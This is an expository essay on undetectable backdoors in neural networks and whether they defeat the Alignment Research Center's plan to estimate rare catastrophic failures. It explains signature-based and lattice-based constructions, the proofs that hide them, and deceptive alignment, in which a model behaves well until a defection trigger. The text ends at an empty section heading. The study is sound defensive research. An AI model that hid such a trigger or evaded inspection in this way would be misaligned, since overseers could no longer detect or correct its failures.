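# Undetectable backdoors and the estimation of hidden failures in neural networks

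## The estimation problem and the objection from hidden backdoors

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, its weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the program does well on examples, and for large networks nobody can tell everything the program will do by reading them. A backdoor is a change that makes a network behave differently on certain inputs and almost identically on all others. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that for some kinds of network, a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that no feasible inspection will find, even if the inspector reads every weight. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in practice, the same sort of assumption that encryption relies on.

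This could be a problem for one research programme in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to estimate how likely a neural network is to do something catastrophic by examining its internals. The method is meant to cover even deliberate failures triggered by a signal that no tester has thought to send. Paul Christiano, who returned as ARC's executive director in 2026, calls the programme a gamble. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives it about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes the work obsolete. Those odds could still justify the research, but if the backdoor theorems apply to what ARC is trying to do, some of those goals are impossible to reach however good the research gets.

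### A probability too small to sample

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* introduces the problem with an imaginary engineering assistant, M, which takes a project description x and outputs a suggested action, M(x). Nearly all the suggestions are fine, but one that led to large-scale harm, such as the construction of a doomsday device, would be unacceptable even once. ARC reserves the word "catastrophic" for behaviour of that kind, so a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian does not count.

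Two more ingredients complete the set-up. The catastrophe detector C is a function that labels an output as catastrophic (1) or not (0). The input distribution D fixes how probable each project description is. The quantity ARC wants is then

Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], for x drawn at random from D.

Tail-risk estimation, which ARC also calls low probability estimation, means estimating this probability when the bad output is rare, even so rare that sampling would never produce one.

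Nobody has a good catastrophe detector yet. ARC's default design is a weaker AI system that people trust, with plenty of time to examine each suggested action, permission to question M about it, and orders to flag anything it cannot follow. This could go wrong in two ways. A much cleverer M might find a harmful action that the weaker system has no chance of recognising. Or harmless but peculiar outputs might fool the detector, and do so more often than real catastrophes occur, which would bury the signal. ARC treats these as a separate problem, and the dispute over backdoors takes a working C for granted. It also assumes that C is too expensive to run on every output once M is in use. (If C were cheap, one could simply block whatever it flagged, although blocking an action in an emergency with no safe fallback might be a catastrophe too.)

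The obvious way to estimate the probability is to draw inputs from D, run M and C on them, and count how often the result is 1. If the true probability is p, it takes about 1/p samples to make seeing a failure likely, and even then there is a 37% chance of having seen none. David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, points out in *Low Probability Estimation* that a tester who has enough computing power for 10,000 runs and sees no catastrophe cannot tell a rate of one in 100,000 from a rate of one in a trillion.

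The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* gives three reasons to care about the difference. A deployed model handles far more inputs than anyone ran in testing, so even a tiny failure rate can produce a failure. The inputs may also change after deployment, which could make a rare failure common. Finally, a model might behave well only because it is being tested, and this is the reason that involves backdoors.

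The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes that analyzing structure can replace sampling. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a detector that outputs 1 only when three conditions all hold. Suppose each condition holds with probability one in a million on D, and an analysis of M, C and D shows that the conditions are independent. Then the probability of catastrophe is their product, 10⁻¹⁸. Plain sampling would need roughly 10¹⁸ runs to estimate this. Measuring each condition separately takes about a million runs, or 3 million in all, and doesn't require observing a catastrophe.

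This enormous saving depends entirely on the three conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. Matolcsi makes this objection with a model that becomes dangerous when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. If each property appears twice in 10,000 prompts, multiplication gives about one in 125 billion. But rude prompts may well tend to be false too, and because that correlation comes from the people who write prompts, studying the weights might not reveal it. Matolcsi reports ARC's answer that the estimate only has to be as good as what the model has learned about such correlations, though after a year at ARC he still could not explain what that standard meant.

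An estimate can still be useful without being very accurate. The Alignment Research Center wants to put an estimator inside a training loop, where one process searches for a distribution D that makes the estimated probability high while another adjusts M to bring it down. Ordinary adversarial training works similarly but has to find an actual input on which the model misbehaves, whereas a good estimator would need only a distribution that gives such inputs some probability.

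### What a backdoor is, and what it means to hide one

Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a network to judge loan applications. The bank tests the finished network on applications it has held back and finds it as accurate as promised. Without telling the bank, the company has kept a backdoor key, a secret that lets its holder produce triggers. A trigger is an input, or a feature of an input, that activates the backdoor. Here the company can take any application and change a few of the last digits of the requested amount so that the network approves the loan, and it can sell this as a service. The bank's tests miss the backdoor because applications with exactly those digits almost never arrive by chance.

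A proof that a backdoor is hidden must specify whom it is hidden from. Cryptographers consider an efficient observer, because an opponent with unlimited time could try every key. An efficient observer is any algorithm whose running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem, such as n² or n³ for a key of n digits, but not 2ⁿ. Cryptographers also tolerate a negligible chance of discovery, meaning one that shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in the key length. For example, 2⁻ⁿ is negligible, but 1/n¹⁰⁰ is not. The total chance stays negligible over repeated attempts, because an efficient observer can make only polynomially many of them, and polynomially many negligible chances add up to a negligible one.

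Suppose an observer is given a network produced by either the honest training procedure or the backdooring one, and must answer "clean" or "backdoored". The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient observer, the probability of answering "backdoored" differs only negligibly between the two cases. It is black-box undetectable if this holds for observers who can only run the network, and white-box undetectable if it holds even for those who can read all the weights.

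### Deceptive alignment as a kind of backdoor

ARC is more concerned about deceptive alignment than about crooked loan companies. Deceptive alignment is the possibility that a model behaves well in training so that it can behave otherwise later. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, a talk about ARC's work, gives a toy example of a model that infers the year each time it receives some documents. It does as asked before 2032 and something else entirely from 2032 on. A tester could feed it newspapers with false dates, but a capable model would probably spot the inconsistencies. Hilton suggests randomising the details the tester cannot guess, such as the president's name, so that the resulting distribution includes a convincing newspaper. The estimator would then have to detect, from the network's internals, that the model behaves badly when a few particular checks pass together.

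Deceptive alignment closely resembles a backdoor, and *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), sets out the comparison. A robustly aligned model, which behaves well in and out of training, corresponds to the clean network, and a deceptively aligned model corresponds to the backdoored one. The clue that training is over, which ARC calls a defection trigger, corresponds to the backdoor's trigger.

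ARC expects a deceptive model to have a much higher probability of catastrophic failure than a benign one, even if both probabilities are tiny. However well a deceptive model distinguishes tests from real deployment, it will sometimes mistake a test for deployment and act catastrophically. A benign model is very unlikely to do this by accident, because catastrophic actions are complicated. The estimator therefore only has to detect the difference between the two probabilities, and doesn't need to estimate either one accurately.

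The main flaw in the correspondence is that the loan company holds a key and chooses its method to defeat the bank's inspection, while ordinary training does neither and is unlikely to produce an elaborate cryptographic construction. This difference weakens the case for applying the theorems' negative results, and some of their positive ones, to ordinary training. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) proves that certain defences work, but its proofs depend on requiring the attacker to cope with a randomly chosen trigger. A deceptive model would not face this restriction, because its trigger would come from its own reasoning about when it is safe to defect. Trained networks are also hard to interpret even without cryptography.

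### The objection

The case against ARC is that if no efficient observer can tell a backdoored network from a clean one, then no efficient estimator can rate the backdoored network as dangerous and the clean one as safe.

If an efficient estimator usually gave a high number for backdoored networks and a low number for clean ones, an observer could detect the backdoor efficiently by picking a threshold between the two and answering "backdoored" whenever the estimate exceeded it. This contradicts the assumption that no efficient observer can detect the backdoor. The argument holds whether the estimator draws samples, analyzes the weights or uses a technique nobody has invented yet.

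Goldwasser and colleagues draw much the same conclusion about a related problem. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a network misclassifies it, and researchers would like to certify that a given network has none. Even if a training method always produced networks without adversarial examples, someone could plant an undetectable backdoor in one of them. Every input to the resulting network would then have an adversarial example, yet no efficient certifier could tell that network from one with none. The objection to ARC is very nearly the same argument, applied to estimating a network's failure rate instead of certifying the network.

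Accurately estimating the average output of an arbitrary efficient function is at least NP-hard, so an efficient method for it would also solve a large class of problems that most computer scientists believe have no efficient solution. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had already responded to this result by arguing that it didn't need accurate estimates, because separating deceptive models from benign ones would be enough. The backdoor objection is more serious because an undetectable backdoor prevents that separation.

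People at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) concede much of this. Hilton told his audience that there may be no efficient way to tell whether a backdoor is present, so an estimator may need advice that points it out. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* grants that if someone could deliberately scramble a model's weights, the standard kind of analysis would be "hopeless in the worst case". ARC's way around this is to watch the network while it trains, which provides more information than the finished weights alone.

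The argument also has a gap. It shows that an estimator must treat the two networks alike, which is a mistake only if their failure probabilities on D differ. Undetectability forces triggers to be extremely rare among the inputs that D normally produces, so the difference depends heavily on the choice of D. Matolcsi recalls Christiano's example of a model that behaves until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. Any distribution a tester can build today gives the right factors an astronomically small probability. A perfect estimator would correctly output an astronomically small number, and the model would still defect on the day someone published the factors. *Where did D go?*, a 2026 forum post, argues more generally that ARC's formal results fix the distribution in advance, whereas whoever plants a backdoor benefits from knowing something about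 deployment that the tester does not.

### Five tasks

Dealing with backdoors involves at least five separate tasks, and a proof that one of them is impossible may not rule out the others. Much of the confusion in this area comes from treating them as a single task.

| Task | What counts as success | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a backdoor (static detection) | A correct verdict on the network, without reference to any particular input | Theorems on hiding; experiments with planted backdoors |
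| Finding a trigger | An actual input that activates the backdoor | Theorems on hiding; experiments with planted backdoors |
| Recognising a trigger when it arrives (runtime detection) | A correct verdict on the input the network is now processing | Theorems on defence and on obfuscation |
| Removing a backdoor | A network, or a way of running it, that no longer responds to triggers | Theorems on defence |
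| Estimating a failure probability | A good enough number for a stated distribution D | Calculations of how often triggers occur; experiments on rare outputs; conjectures about training; theorems on hiding, by way of the threshold argument |

Detecting a backdoor is different from finding its trigger, as one of Goldwasser and colleagues' constructions shows. The construction adds an undisguised digital signature check to the network. Someone who reads the weights may see the check, but no efficient procedure will find an input that passes it.

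A backdoor can sometimes be neutralised without being found. Goldwasser and colleagues show that averaging a network's output over many slightly noisy copies of an input can do this, provided that triggers differ from ordinary inputs by less than a known amount and the correct answers vary smoothly from one input to the next.

In runtime detection, the defender can examine the suspicious input itself, which a static inspector doesn't have. Christiano and colleagues chose to study it for this reason, because Goldwasser and colleagues had shown how badly a defender who has only the network can fail. Runtime detection would often be enough for deceptive alignment, because a developer can run a monitor alongside the model and step in when an input looks like a trigger. However, it doesn't provide a figure for the risk before deployment, which an estimator is meant to provide.

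Estimation can be easy even when finding a trigger is infeasible. The Alignment Research Center describes a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a standard scrambling of any text into 256 bits. If one particular output counts as the catastrophe, nobody knows a feasible way to find an input that produces it. But the function scrambles so thoroughly that one can treat its output as random and estimate the probability of catastrophe as about 2⁻²⁵⁶ without searching for such an input.

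## Proofs that a backdoor can be hidden from anyone who only runs the network

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a well-made backdoor can be hidden in any kind of classifier from an inspector who can submit inputs and read the outputs but can't look inside the network. Their construction uses digital signatures, a standard cryptographic tool, and most of the proof consists of showing that anyone who detected the backdoor would also have broken the signature.

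### Digital signatures

A digital signature is a string of bits that accompanies a message and lets other people check who signed it. The signer first generates two matching keys. The signing key is secret, and the signer uses it to compute a signature σ for a message m. The verification key is public, and anyone can use it to run an algorithm that accepts or rejects σ as a signature for m. Because σ depends on m, nobody can reuse it on a different message, as they could with a scanned ink signature.

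Unforgeability is what makes signatures useful. Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest (1988), in *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks*, defined it against a forger who knows the verification key and can ask the real signer to sign any messages, choosing each one after seeing the earlier signatures. They compare the signer to a notary, who has to sign more or less whatever people bring in. The forger wins by producing a valid signature for any message that the signer never signed, even a nonsensical one. A scheme is unforgeable if every efficient forger has only a negligible chance of winning.

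Letting the forger request signatures matters because some schemes can be broken only that way. In one by Michael Rabin, the signer publishes a number N, the product of two secret primes, and signs a message by finding its square root modulo N. Forging a signature for a given message from the public key alone is as hard as factoring N. But a forger who can request signatures can pick a random x and ask for a signature on x². The signer can't tell which square root the forger started from, and about half the time returns one that lets the forger compute a prime factor of N and then sign any message.

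Nobody has proved that unforgeable signatures exist, so the backdoor theorem has to assume it. This assumption is mild by cryptographic standards, because Rompel proved in *One-Way Functions are Necessary and Sufficient for Secure Signatures* that such signatures exist exactly when one-way functions do. One-way functions are easy to compute and hard to invert. The proof that signatures require them takes only a few lines. Key generation turns random bits into a public key, and anyone who could invert it would obtain a working signing key, so key generation in a secure scheme must be a one-way function.

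Particular schemes may still turn out to be weak. In November 2026 Anthropic announced a quantum attack on some of the lattice problems behind ML-DSA, a US signature standard. CIRG judged in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack falls far short of breaking the standard. The theorem would still hold if any one scheme were broken, because an attacker could switch to another that was still secure.

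### A classifier with a signature check inside

Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a simpler backdoor that needs no cryptography. The attacker divides the input's coordinates into n groups and picks a secret pattern of n bits. For each group, the network computes whether the number of non-negative values is odd or even. If all n results match the pattern, the network returns the attacker's chosen output; otherwise, it returns the original classifier's output. Someone who knows the pattern can make any input match it by flipping the sign of at most one value per group.

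This already hides the backdoor from an observer who can only run the network, since each query tests only one of 2ⁿ possible patterns. But anyone who reads the weights can copy the pattern, and someone who collected enough triggered inputs could work it out without reading the weights.

A digital signature fixes both problems. Checking a signature requires only the verification key, which doesn't help anyone sign, so the network can recognise a trigger without containing anything that would help someone make one.

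The full construction treats each input as three parts, (w, y, σ). Most of the input is w. The single bit y encodes the output that the attacker wants, and the last n bits are read as a signature on w and y together. If h is the original classifier and vk the verification key, the backdoored classifier h′ is

h′(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y, if σ is a valid signature on (w, y) under vk;

h′(w, y, σ) = h(w, y, σ), otherwise.

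The backdoor key is the signing key. To trigger the backdoor, the key's holder leaves w unchanged, sets y to 0 for an output of +1 or to 1 for −1, signs the pair (w, y), and writes the signature σ into the last n bits. This changes at most n + 1 bits, however long the input is. In the loan example, w would hold the applicant's name, age, income and most of the requested amount, while y and σ would occupy digits too small to matter to the decision.

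The attacker doesn't need the training data, and h doesn't have to be a neural network. But the input must be longer than n + 1 bits to leave room for the signature.

### Why running the network doesn't reveal the backdoor

Black-box undetectability can now be written as a formula. Honest training produces h and backdooring produces h′. Write A^h for an observer A who runs h, choosing each input in light of the earlier answers. The requirement is that, for every data distribution and every efficient observer A,

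|Pr[A^h = 1] − Pr[A^h′ = 1]| ≤ negl(n).

An answer of 1 means "backdoored", and negl(n) is a negligible function of the key length n. The probabilities are taken over the randomness in training, key generation and the observer's choices.

We can prove that the signature construction meets this definition by comparing two runs of the same observer with the same random choices, one on h and one on an h′ built from that same h. The observer makes the same queries in both runs as long as the networks give the same answers, so the runs can diverge only if it submits an input on which h and h′ differ. Any such input contains a valid signature, which the observer must have forged because it doesn't have the signing key.

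If two experiments go identically unless some event F happens, the probability of any given result differs between them by at most Pr[F] (the Difference Lemma in Shoup's *Sequences of Games*, 2004). Here F is the event that the observer submits a valid signature, so the observer's ability to tell the networks apart is at most Pr[F].

It remains to show that F is very unlikely. Suppose an efficient observer submitted valid signatures with more than negligible probability. A forger with only a verification key could then train a classifier honestly, attach a signature check using that key, and let the observer query the result. The forger would check each query for a valid signature and output the first valid one as a forgery. The forger would therefore break the signature scheme efficiently, which the theorem assumes nobody can do.

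Suppose, for example, that no forger with comparable resources succeeds with probability above 2⁻¹⁰⁰. An observer who flags a clean network as backdoored with probability 3% will flag a backdoored network with the same probability, give or take 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

An efficient observer can run the bank's accuracy test, so the theorem implies that h′ passes it as often as h does. Likewise, any efficient estimator of catastrophic risk that only runs the model and looks at the outputs will produce each estimate equally often for the two networks, apart from a negligible difference. Plain sampling would be expected to fail here, since it would miss much more common failures too. The theorem shows that no efficient way of choosing the inputs more cleverly would help. It doesn't rule out the Alignment Research Center's proposal, which involves looking inside the network.

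The forging argument also proves that even someone who reads the whole network has no efficient way to find an input on which h and h′ differ. This is because the forger built h′ without the signing key, so it could have shown the observer all the weights of h′.

Recognising a trigger when it arrives is much easier. A defender who has located the check can run it on each incoming input and see whether it accepts.

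### Why seeing triggers doesn't help anyone make new ones

The loan company in the example sells its triggers, so other people will see some of them. If it used Rabin's scheme, a customer could in principle buy a signature on a carefully chosen application and work out the signing key from it. Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor non-replicable if seeing some triggers doesn't help anyone make new ones.

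Their definition of non-replicability compares two attackers who both have the complete backdoored network. One can also request triggered versions of as many inputs as an efficient algorithm has time for. Each attacker tries to produce a pair of nearby inputs that the network classifies differently, but the one who can make requests can't submit a triggered input it was given. The backdoor is non-replicable if, for every efficient attacker with the ability to make requests, some efficient attacker without it succeeds almost exactly as often.

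The definition has to be a comparison because the original classifier may have adversarial examples of its own, and no backdoor could prevent people from finding those. If honest training produced a classifier with none, the definition would guarantee that nobody without the key could find a new adversarial example, even after seeing many.

The proof shows that an attacker who isn't given real triggers can make imitations instead. This unaided attacker generates a fresh pair of keys, puts the new verification key into a copy of the network, and runs the aided attacker's method on that copy. Whenever the method needs a trigger, the unaided attacker makes one with the new signing key. The method eventually outputs a pair of inputs, one an altered version of the other. The altered input can't carry a valid new signature, because that would be a forgery. The method must therefore have exploited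 a weakness in the original classifier, which is also present in the real backdoored network.

This argument requires a slightly stronger form of unforgeability, in which a second valid signature on an already signed message also counts as a forgery. Some schemes allow many signatures for one message, and a customer who could turn one into another would have a new trigger, though only for the same application and decision.

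Non-replicability doesn't guarantee that the key gives its holder much advantage. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, object that the 2022 paper never analysed whether someone without the key could find adversarial examples as good as the planted ones. If the bank's classifier was already easy to fool, people could fool it without buying a trigger.

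*Backdoors in ML Models*, lecture notes by Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu (2026), gives a partial answer. If a classifier is wrong on even 1% of inputs made of d independent random bits, almost every input is within roughly √d bit flips of a mistake, which is on the order of a thousand flips for a million bits. When inputs are long, a signature can be far shorter than √d, and it works on every input rather than almost every one. The key-holder can therefore use fewer flips than this general bound, but a particular classifier might have mistakes much closer than the bound.

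### What a reader of the network can see

*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, a 2026 paper on backdoors in image classifiers, describes the undisguised signature check as easy to discover by inspecting the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues show that the check for one lattice-based signature fits into a network only four layers deep. They think this might make the check harder to spot, because such a network would look more like an ordinarily trained one, but they could not prove that someone inspecting the weights would miss it. They also left open whether a backdoor could be both non-replicable and white-box undetectable. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) later achieved both by scrambling the whole network.

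Finding the signature check helps greatly in estimating risk, because it shows that the network has a second mode of behaviour and exactly what triggers it, even though no one can produce an example. The risk estimate then depends on how often inputs contain valid signatures, and natural inputs almost never do.

The theorem is also about an attacker who builds the network on purpose, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce a signature check by accident. Bogdanov and colleagues note that cryptographic functions almost always come from careful design, and that small changes can destroy their security. Most rely on exact arithmetic in rigid mathematical structures, which is hard to express in a system that learns from noisy data. They argue that one common ingredient of machine learning is an exception, but that ingredient isn't a signature scheme.

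However, the part of the proof that rules out detection by black-box observers doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. It requires only two networks that agree on every input an observer could feasibly find. Christiano's imagined model that behaves differently when given the factors of RSA-2048 would meet that condition for as long as nobody can factor the number, even without a key-holder. Running the model would not reveal this behaviour, whether someone had planted it or it had arisen in training.

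## Proofs that a backdoor can be hidden from anyone who reads the weights

An undisguised signature check is easy to spot in the weights because honest training would not produce one. Goldwasser and colleagues' second construction avoids this problem by adding nothing to the network. Some training methods fill part of a network with random numbers and never change them. The attacker draws those numbers from a slightly different distribution, but they look like the ordinary random numbers that someone reading every weight would expect to find there.

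### Random features with a hidden direction

The training method is called random Fourier features, and Rahimi and Recht introduced it in 2007. The network has one hidden layer of m units. Each unit takes the input x, a list of d numbers, and computes a feature

φ(x) = cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b)).

Here g is a list of d random weights, each drawn from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). The inner product ⟨g, x⟩ is what you get by multiplying each weight by the matching input coordinate and adding up the results. The phase b is a random number between 0 and 1. Every unit has its own g and b, and the network outputs the sign, +1 or −1, of

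w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + … + w_mφ_m(x).

Training adjusts only the output weights w₁, …, w_m.

A cosine changes sign when its angle grows by half a turn. The attacker picks a secret vector s, which serves as the backdoor key, and draws every g so that ⟨g, s⟩ is almost exactly a whole number plus one half. To trigger the backdoor, the key-holder adds s to the input. For some whole number k,

⟨g, x + s⟩ = ⟨g, x⟩ + ⟨g, s⟩ ≈ ⟨g, x⟩ + k + ½,

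and therefore φ(x + s) ≈ −φ(x).

Suppose ⟨g, x⟩ + b is 0.1 for some unit, so its feature is cos 36°, or about 0.81. If ⟨g, s⟩ is 3.5, the triggered input raises 0.1 to 3.6, and the feature becomes −0.81. The whole number k varies from unit to unit, but every feature changes sign, so the weighted sum also changes sign and the output flips. This works for any output weights, so the attacker can train them honestly on the bank's own data.

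The sign flips are slightly inexact because ⟨g, s⟩ is only close to a half-integer, but the attacker can make the error smaller than any chosen power of 1/d. The proof assumes that the weighted sum is never tiny on valid inputs, since otherwise the error could undo the flip. An input that breaks this assumption is so close to the boundary between +1 and −1 that standard methods would find an adversarial example for it anyway.

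The key can alter as few as d^ε of the input's d coordinates, for any fixed ε above zero. With a million coordinates and ε = 1/3, the key alters 100 of them, and its length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is 20.

### Why the weights look random

Each unit's g is a point in d-dimensional space. Honest training produces a round cloud of points. In the backdoored network, the points lie in thin, evenly spaced layers at right angles to s, which cryptographers call Gaussian pancakes. For a key of length 20, the layers are 1/20 apart, while the cloud has a spread of about 1 in every direction.

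Anyone who knows s can see the layers by measuring how far each point lies along it. Along almost any other direction, the points approximately follow a bell curve and the layers are not visible, and there are far too many directions to try them all. Common backdoor detectors use spectral methods, which look for directions where the data are unusually spread out. These methods fail here because the cloud is about as wide along s as along any other direction.

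The proof that nothing else works efficiently relies on a problem called continuous learning with errors. The solver receives many pairs (y, z), where y is a list of standard normal numbers, and has to decide between two cases. Either every z is a uniformly random number between 0 and 1, or every z is the fractional part of γ⟨y, u⟩ + e, where u is a secret direction, γ is a known scale and e is a little random noise. In the second case, the y's from pairs with z close to ½ form the pancakes.

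Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang showed in 2021 that this problem is hard if certain lattice problems are. A lattice is the set of points you can reach by adding whole-number multiples of some given vectors, like the corners of a skewed grid. In hundreds of dimensions, nobody knows an efficient way to find lattice vectors that are close to the shortest possible. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that no efficient quantum algorithm can do this for every lattice, or that none can approximate the length of the shortest vector for every lattice. This is a worst-case assumption, but an efficient method that worked on typical random instances would also solve the hardest lattices, so the attacker doesn't have to worry that the random numbers in the network happen to be an easy case.

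Suppose an inspector could efficiently tell backdoored networks from clean ones. Someone with a batch of vectors of unknown origin could use them as the first-layer weights, draw the phases, train the output weights honestly and give the inspector the resulting network. The network would be backdoored only if the vectors were pancakes rather than standard normal, so the inspector's answer would reveal where the vectors came from. Under the assumption, no efficient method can do this, so no such inspector can exist. The same argument works if the inspector also has the training data, because the attacker used the data exactly as an honest trainer would.

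Checking the training run may therefore not be enough. The backdoored network would pass even if the client demanded cryptographic proof that the seller ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. Showing the client the random numbers doesn't help either, since they look random. The client has to control where they come from, for instance by supplying them or generating them jointly with the seller through a coin-flipping protocol. This works if the client is only renting computing power, but Goldwasser and colleagues point out that it is much harder when the client is also paying the seller to decide how to train the network.

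This backdoor also has weaknesses that the signature version doesn't. A customer who has both an application and its triggered version can subtract one from the other to get s, then use s to trigger the backdoor on any application. The proof covers only networks whose first-layer weights stay as they were drawn. Most training adjusts every layer, and the 2022 paper left open whether the backdoor would survive such training.

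### The version for ReLU networks

Goldwasser and colleagues also sketch a backdoor for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which are much more common than cosines. A ReLU outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. In this network, each feature is ReLU(⟨g, x⟩), and the output is +1 if the average of the features exceeds a threshold. The attacker gives the g's slightly more spread along a secret direction s, a vector of length 1 with few nonzero entries. Adding a multiple of s to an input makes the inner products vary more. Because ReLUs replace negative values with 0, the average goes up and the output becomes +1. This backdoor can't change an output that is already +1.

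Detecting the extra spread is a case of sparse principal component analysis, the search for a direction of high variance that involves only a few coordinates. The evidence that this is hard comes from the planted clique conjecture. It concerns a random graph in which each pair of N points is connected with probability ½. If someone then secretly connects every pair within a group much smaller than √N, forming a clique, the conjecture is that no efficient algorithm can detect the change. This conjecture gives less protection than the lattice assumption, because searching all groups of a few times log N points would expose the clique in time N^(O(log N)), which is only a little slower than polynomial.

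The key also gives its holder little advantage in this network. For an input of length 1, the average feature is about 0.40. If the attacker has doubled the variance along s, adding 2s to a length-1 input at right angles to s raises the average to about 1.20. But in a clean network with many units, the average depends almost entirely on the input's length, so anyone can get 1.20 by tripling the input, which is also a change of length 2. The key-holder's only advantage is being able to alter fewer coordinates. The construction is mainly evidence that the method isn't limited to cosines.

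### What this means for certifying robustness

With a white-box undetectable backdoor, a network can have an adversarial example for every input and still look just like a robust one. An efficient certifier that never approves a non-robust network must therefore reject all but a negligible fraction of clean networks, even if they are all perfectly robust. An efficient certifier that is allowed mistakes still can't distinguish the two, so if it approves 90% of clean networks, it will also approve about 90% of backdoored ones.

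This matters in practice only if the clean networks are robust to input changes of the size the backdoor uses. Goldwasser and colleagues cite some theory and experiments suggesting that networks with random hidden layers resist adversarial examples, and their construction allows the output weights to be trained with a method designed for robustness. However, Bogdanov and colleagues, crediting Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn, report that someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides.

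The distances involved make this plausible. In a clean random Fourier network, the correlation between the features of two inputs a distance r apart is about exp(−2π²r²). The key has length at least 2, where the correlation is below 10⁻³⁴, so the features of x and of a point that far away are practically unrelated. A certifier would be right not to certify such a network as robust at that distance. The backdoor is still hidden, but the network was already fragile without it. A real obstacle to certification would need a training method that produces robust networks and also allows a white-box undetectable backdoor. The constructions based on obfuscation come closer to providing one.

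Conversely, if an efficient certifier works for networks from some training method, nobody can undetectably plant a backdoor of this kind in them. One way to get such a certificate is to limit how much each layer can stretch the distance between two inputs, so that a small change to the input can't cause a large change in the output. This limit doesn't prevent the opposite failure, in which two very different inputs get nearly the same output.

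### A secret in a compressing first layer

Bogdanov and colleagues plant a backdoor that causes this opposite failure. They call two different inputs with almost identical outputs a collision. Collisions matter in systems that compare outputs, such as an image-matching system that checks whether a new picture resembles one on a blocklist. Someone who could produce collisions could make an innocent picture match a banned one.

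The network's first layer compresses an input of d numbers into m numbers, where m is much smaller than d, by multiplying it by an m × d matrix A of standard normal numbers. This is a standard technique, because random compression approximately preserves the distances between typical inputs. The backdoor key is a vector z whose entries are each +1 or −1, chosen together with A so that Az is almost zero. Since A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax, the key-holder can add z to any input x and the rest of the network will receive almost the same numbers as for x.

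Planting the key is easy. The attacker picks z at random and draws each row g of the matrix honestly, then replaces it with

a = g + ((t − ⟨g, z⟩)/d) z,

where t is a tiny random number. This makes ⟨a, z⟩ equal to t. Because ⟨g, z⟩ is usually around √d in size, each weight moves by only about 1/√d. For an image of 784 pixels that is about 0.04, while the weights themselves are typically around 1.

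### How close the two distributions are

Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the statistical distance between the distributions of clean and backdoored matrices is at most about √(m/d), ignoring logarithmic factors. Statistical distance is the largest difference any test could have in its probability of flagging a sample from one distribution rather than the other, with no limit on computing time. The backdoor is statistically undetectable in the sense that this distance goes to zero as d grows relative to m. The proof doesn't assume that any problem is computationally hard.

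The proof works by counting. For a given matrix A, let N(A) be the number of ±1 vectors that A sends close enough to zero to serve as a key. The attacker could have arrived at A by starting from any of these vectors, so planting produces A with a likelihood proportional to its normal likelihood times N(A). If every matrix had the same number of possible keys, the clean and backdoored distributions would be identical. The numbers do vary, but the proof shows that

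E[N²]/E[N]² ≤ 1 + O((m/d) log(d/m) + e^(−cm))

for some constant c above zero, when the closeness required of a key is around 2^(−d/m). This means that N(A) is close to its average for almost all matrices.

The guarantee is weaker than the cryptographic definition in one respect, because √(m/d) is not negligible. A simple test, adding up the squares of all the entries in the matrix, gets close to the limit. The expected total is md for a clean matrix but about m(d − 1) for a backdoored one, because each row can no longer vary along z. With m = 100 and d = 10,000, this test flags backdoored matrices about 3 percentage points more often than clean ones. The test is nearly useless on a single network, but a client who had bought a thousand from the same seller could add up the totals and guess correctly whether they were backdoored almost 87% of the time.

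### Why only the key-holder can find collisions

Someone without the key has to find a nonzero list of small whole numbers that A sends close to zero. If the worst-case lattice problems are hard, no efficient algorithm can find one that gets anywhere near as close to zero as the planted z. Bogdanov and colleagues measure the strength of a backdoor by dividing the smallest output gap an outsider can efficiently achieve by the largest gap the key-holder ever has to accept. A strength above 1 means that the key-holder can always achieve a smaller gap than an outsider efficiently can. They prove a strength of roughly 2^(d/m)/√(dm), reduced by a factor for distortion in the later layers. With d = 10,000 and m = 500, this comes to about 470, ignoring constants and that reduction.

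Their theorem puts three conditions on the network:

- The first layer is a compressing matrix of standard normal numbers, and training never changes it.
- The later layers, taken together, neither stretch nor shrink distances too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

The limit on stretching in the later layers ensures that x and x + z still have similar outputs at the end of the network. Because shrinking is also limited, any collision must come from the first layer, so an outsider who found one would have solved the hard problem. The limit on shrinking rules out ordinary ReLUs, which send all negative numbers to 0, and any later layer that compresses, so it excludes a standard classifier that ends in ten outputs for ten categories.

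Hiding the key requires only the condition on the first layer, because no later layer can make two nearly identical distributions easier to tell apart. An attacker could therefore still hide z in a classifier with a frozen random first layer, though outsiders might find many collisions of their own. The theorem doesn't cover large language models, because their training normally adjusts the first layer too.

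### Tests on clothing images and random matrices

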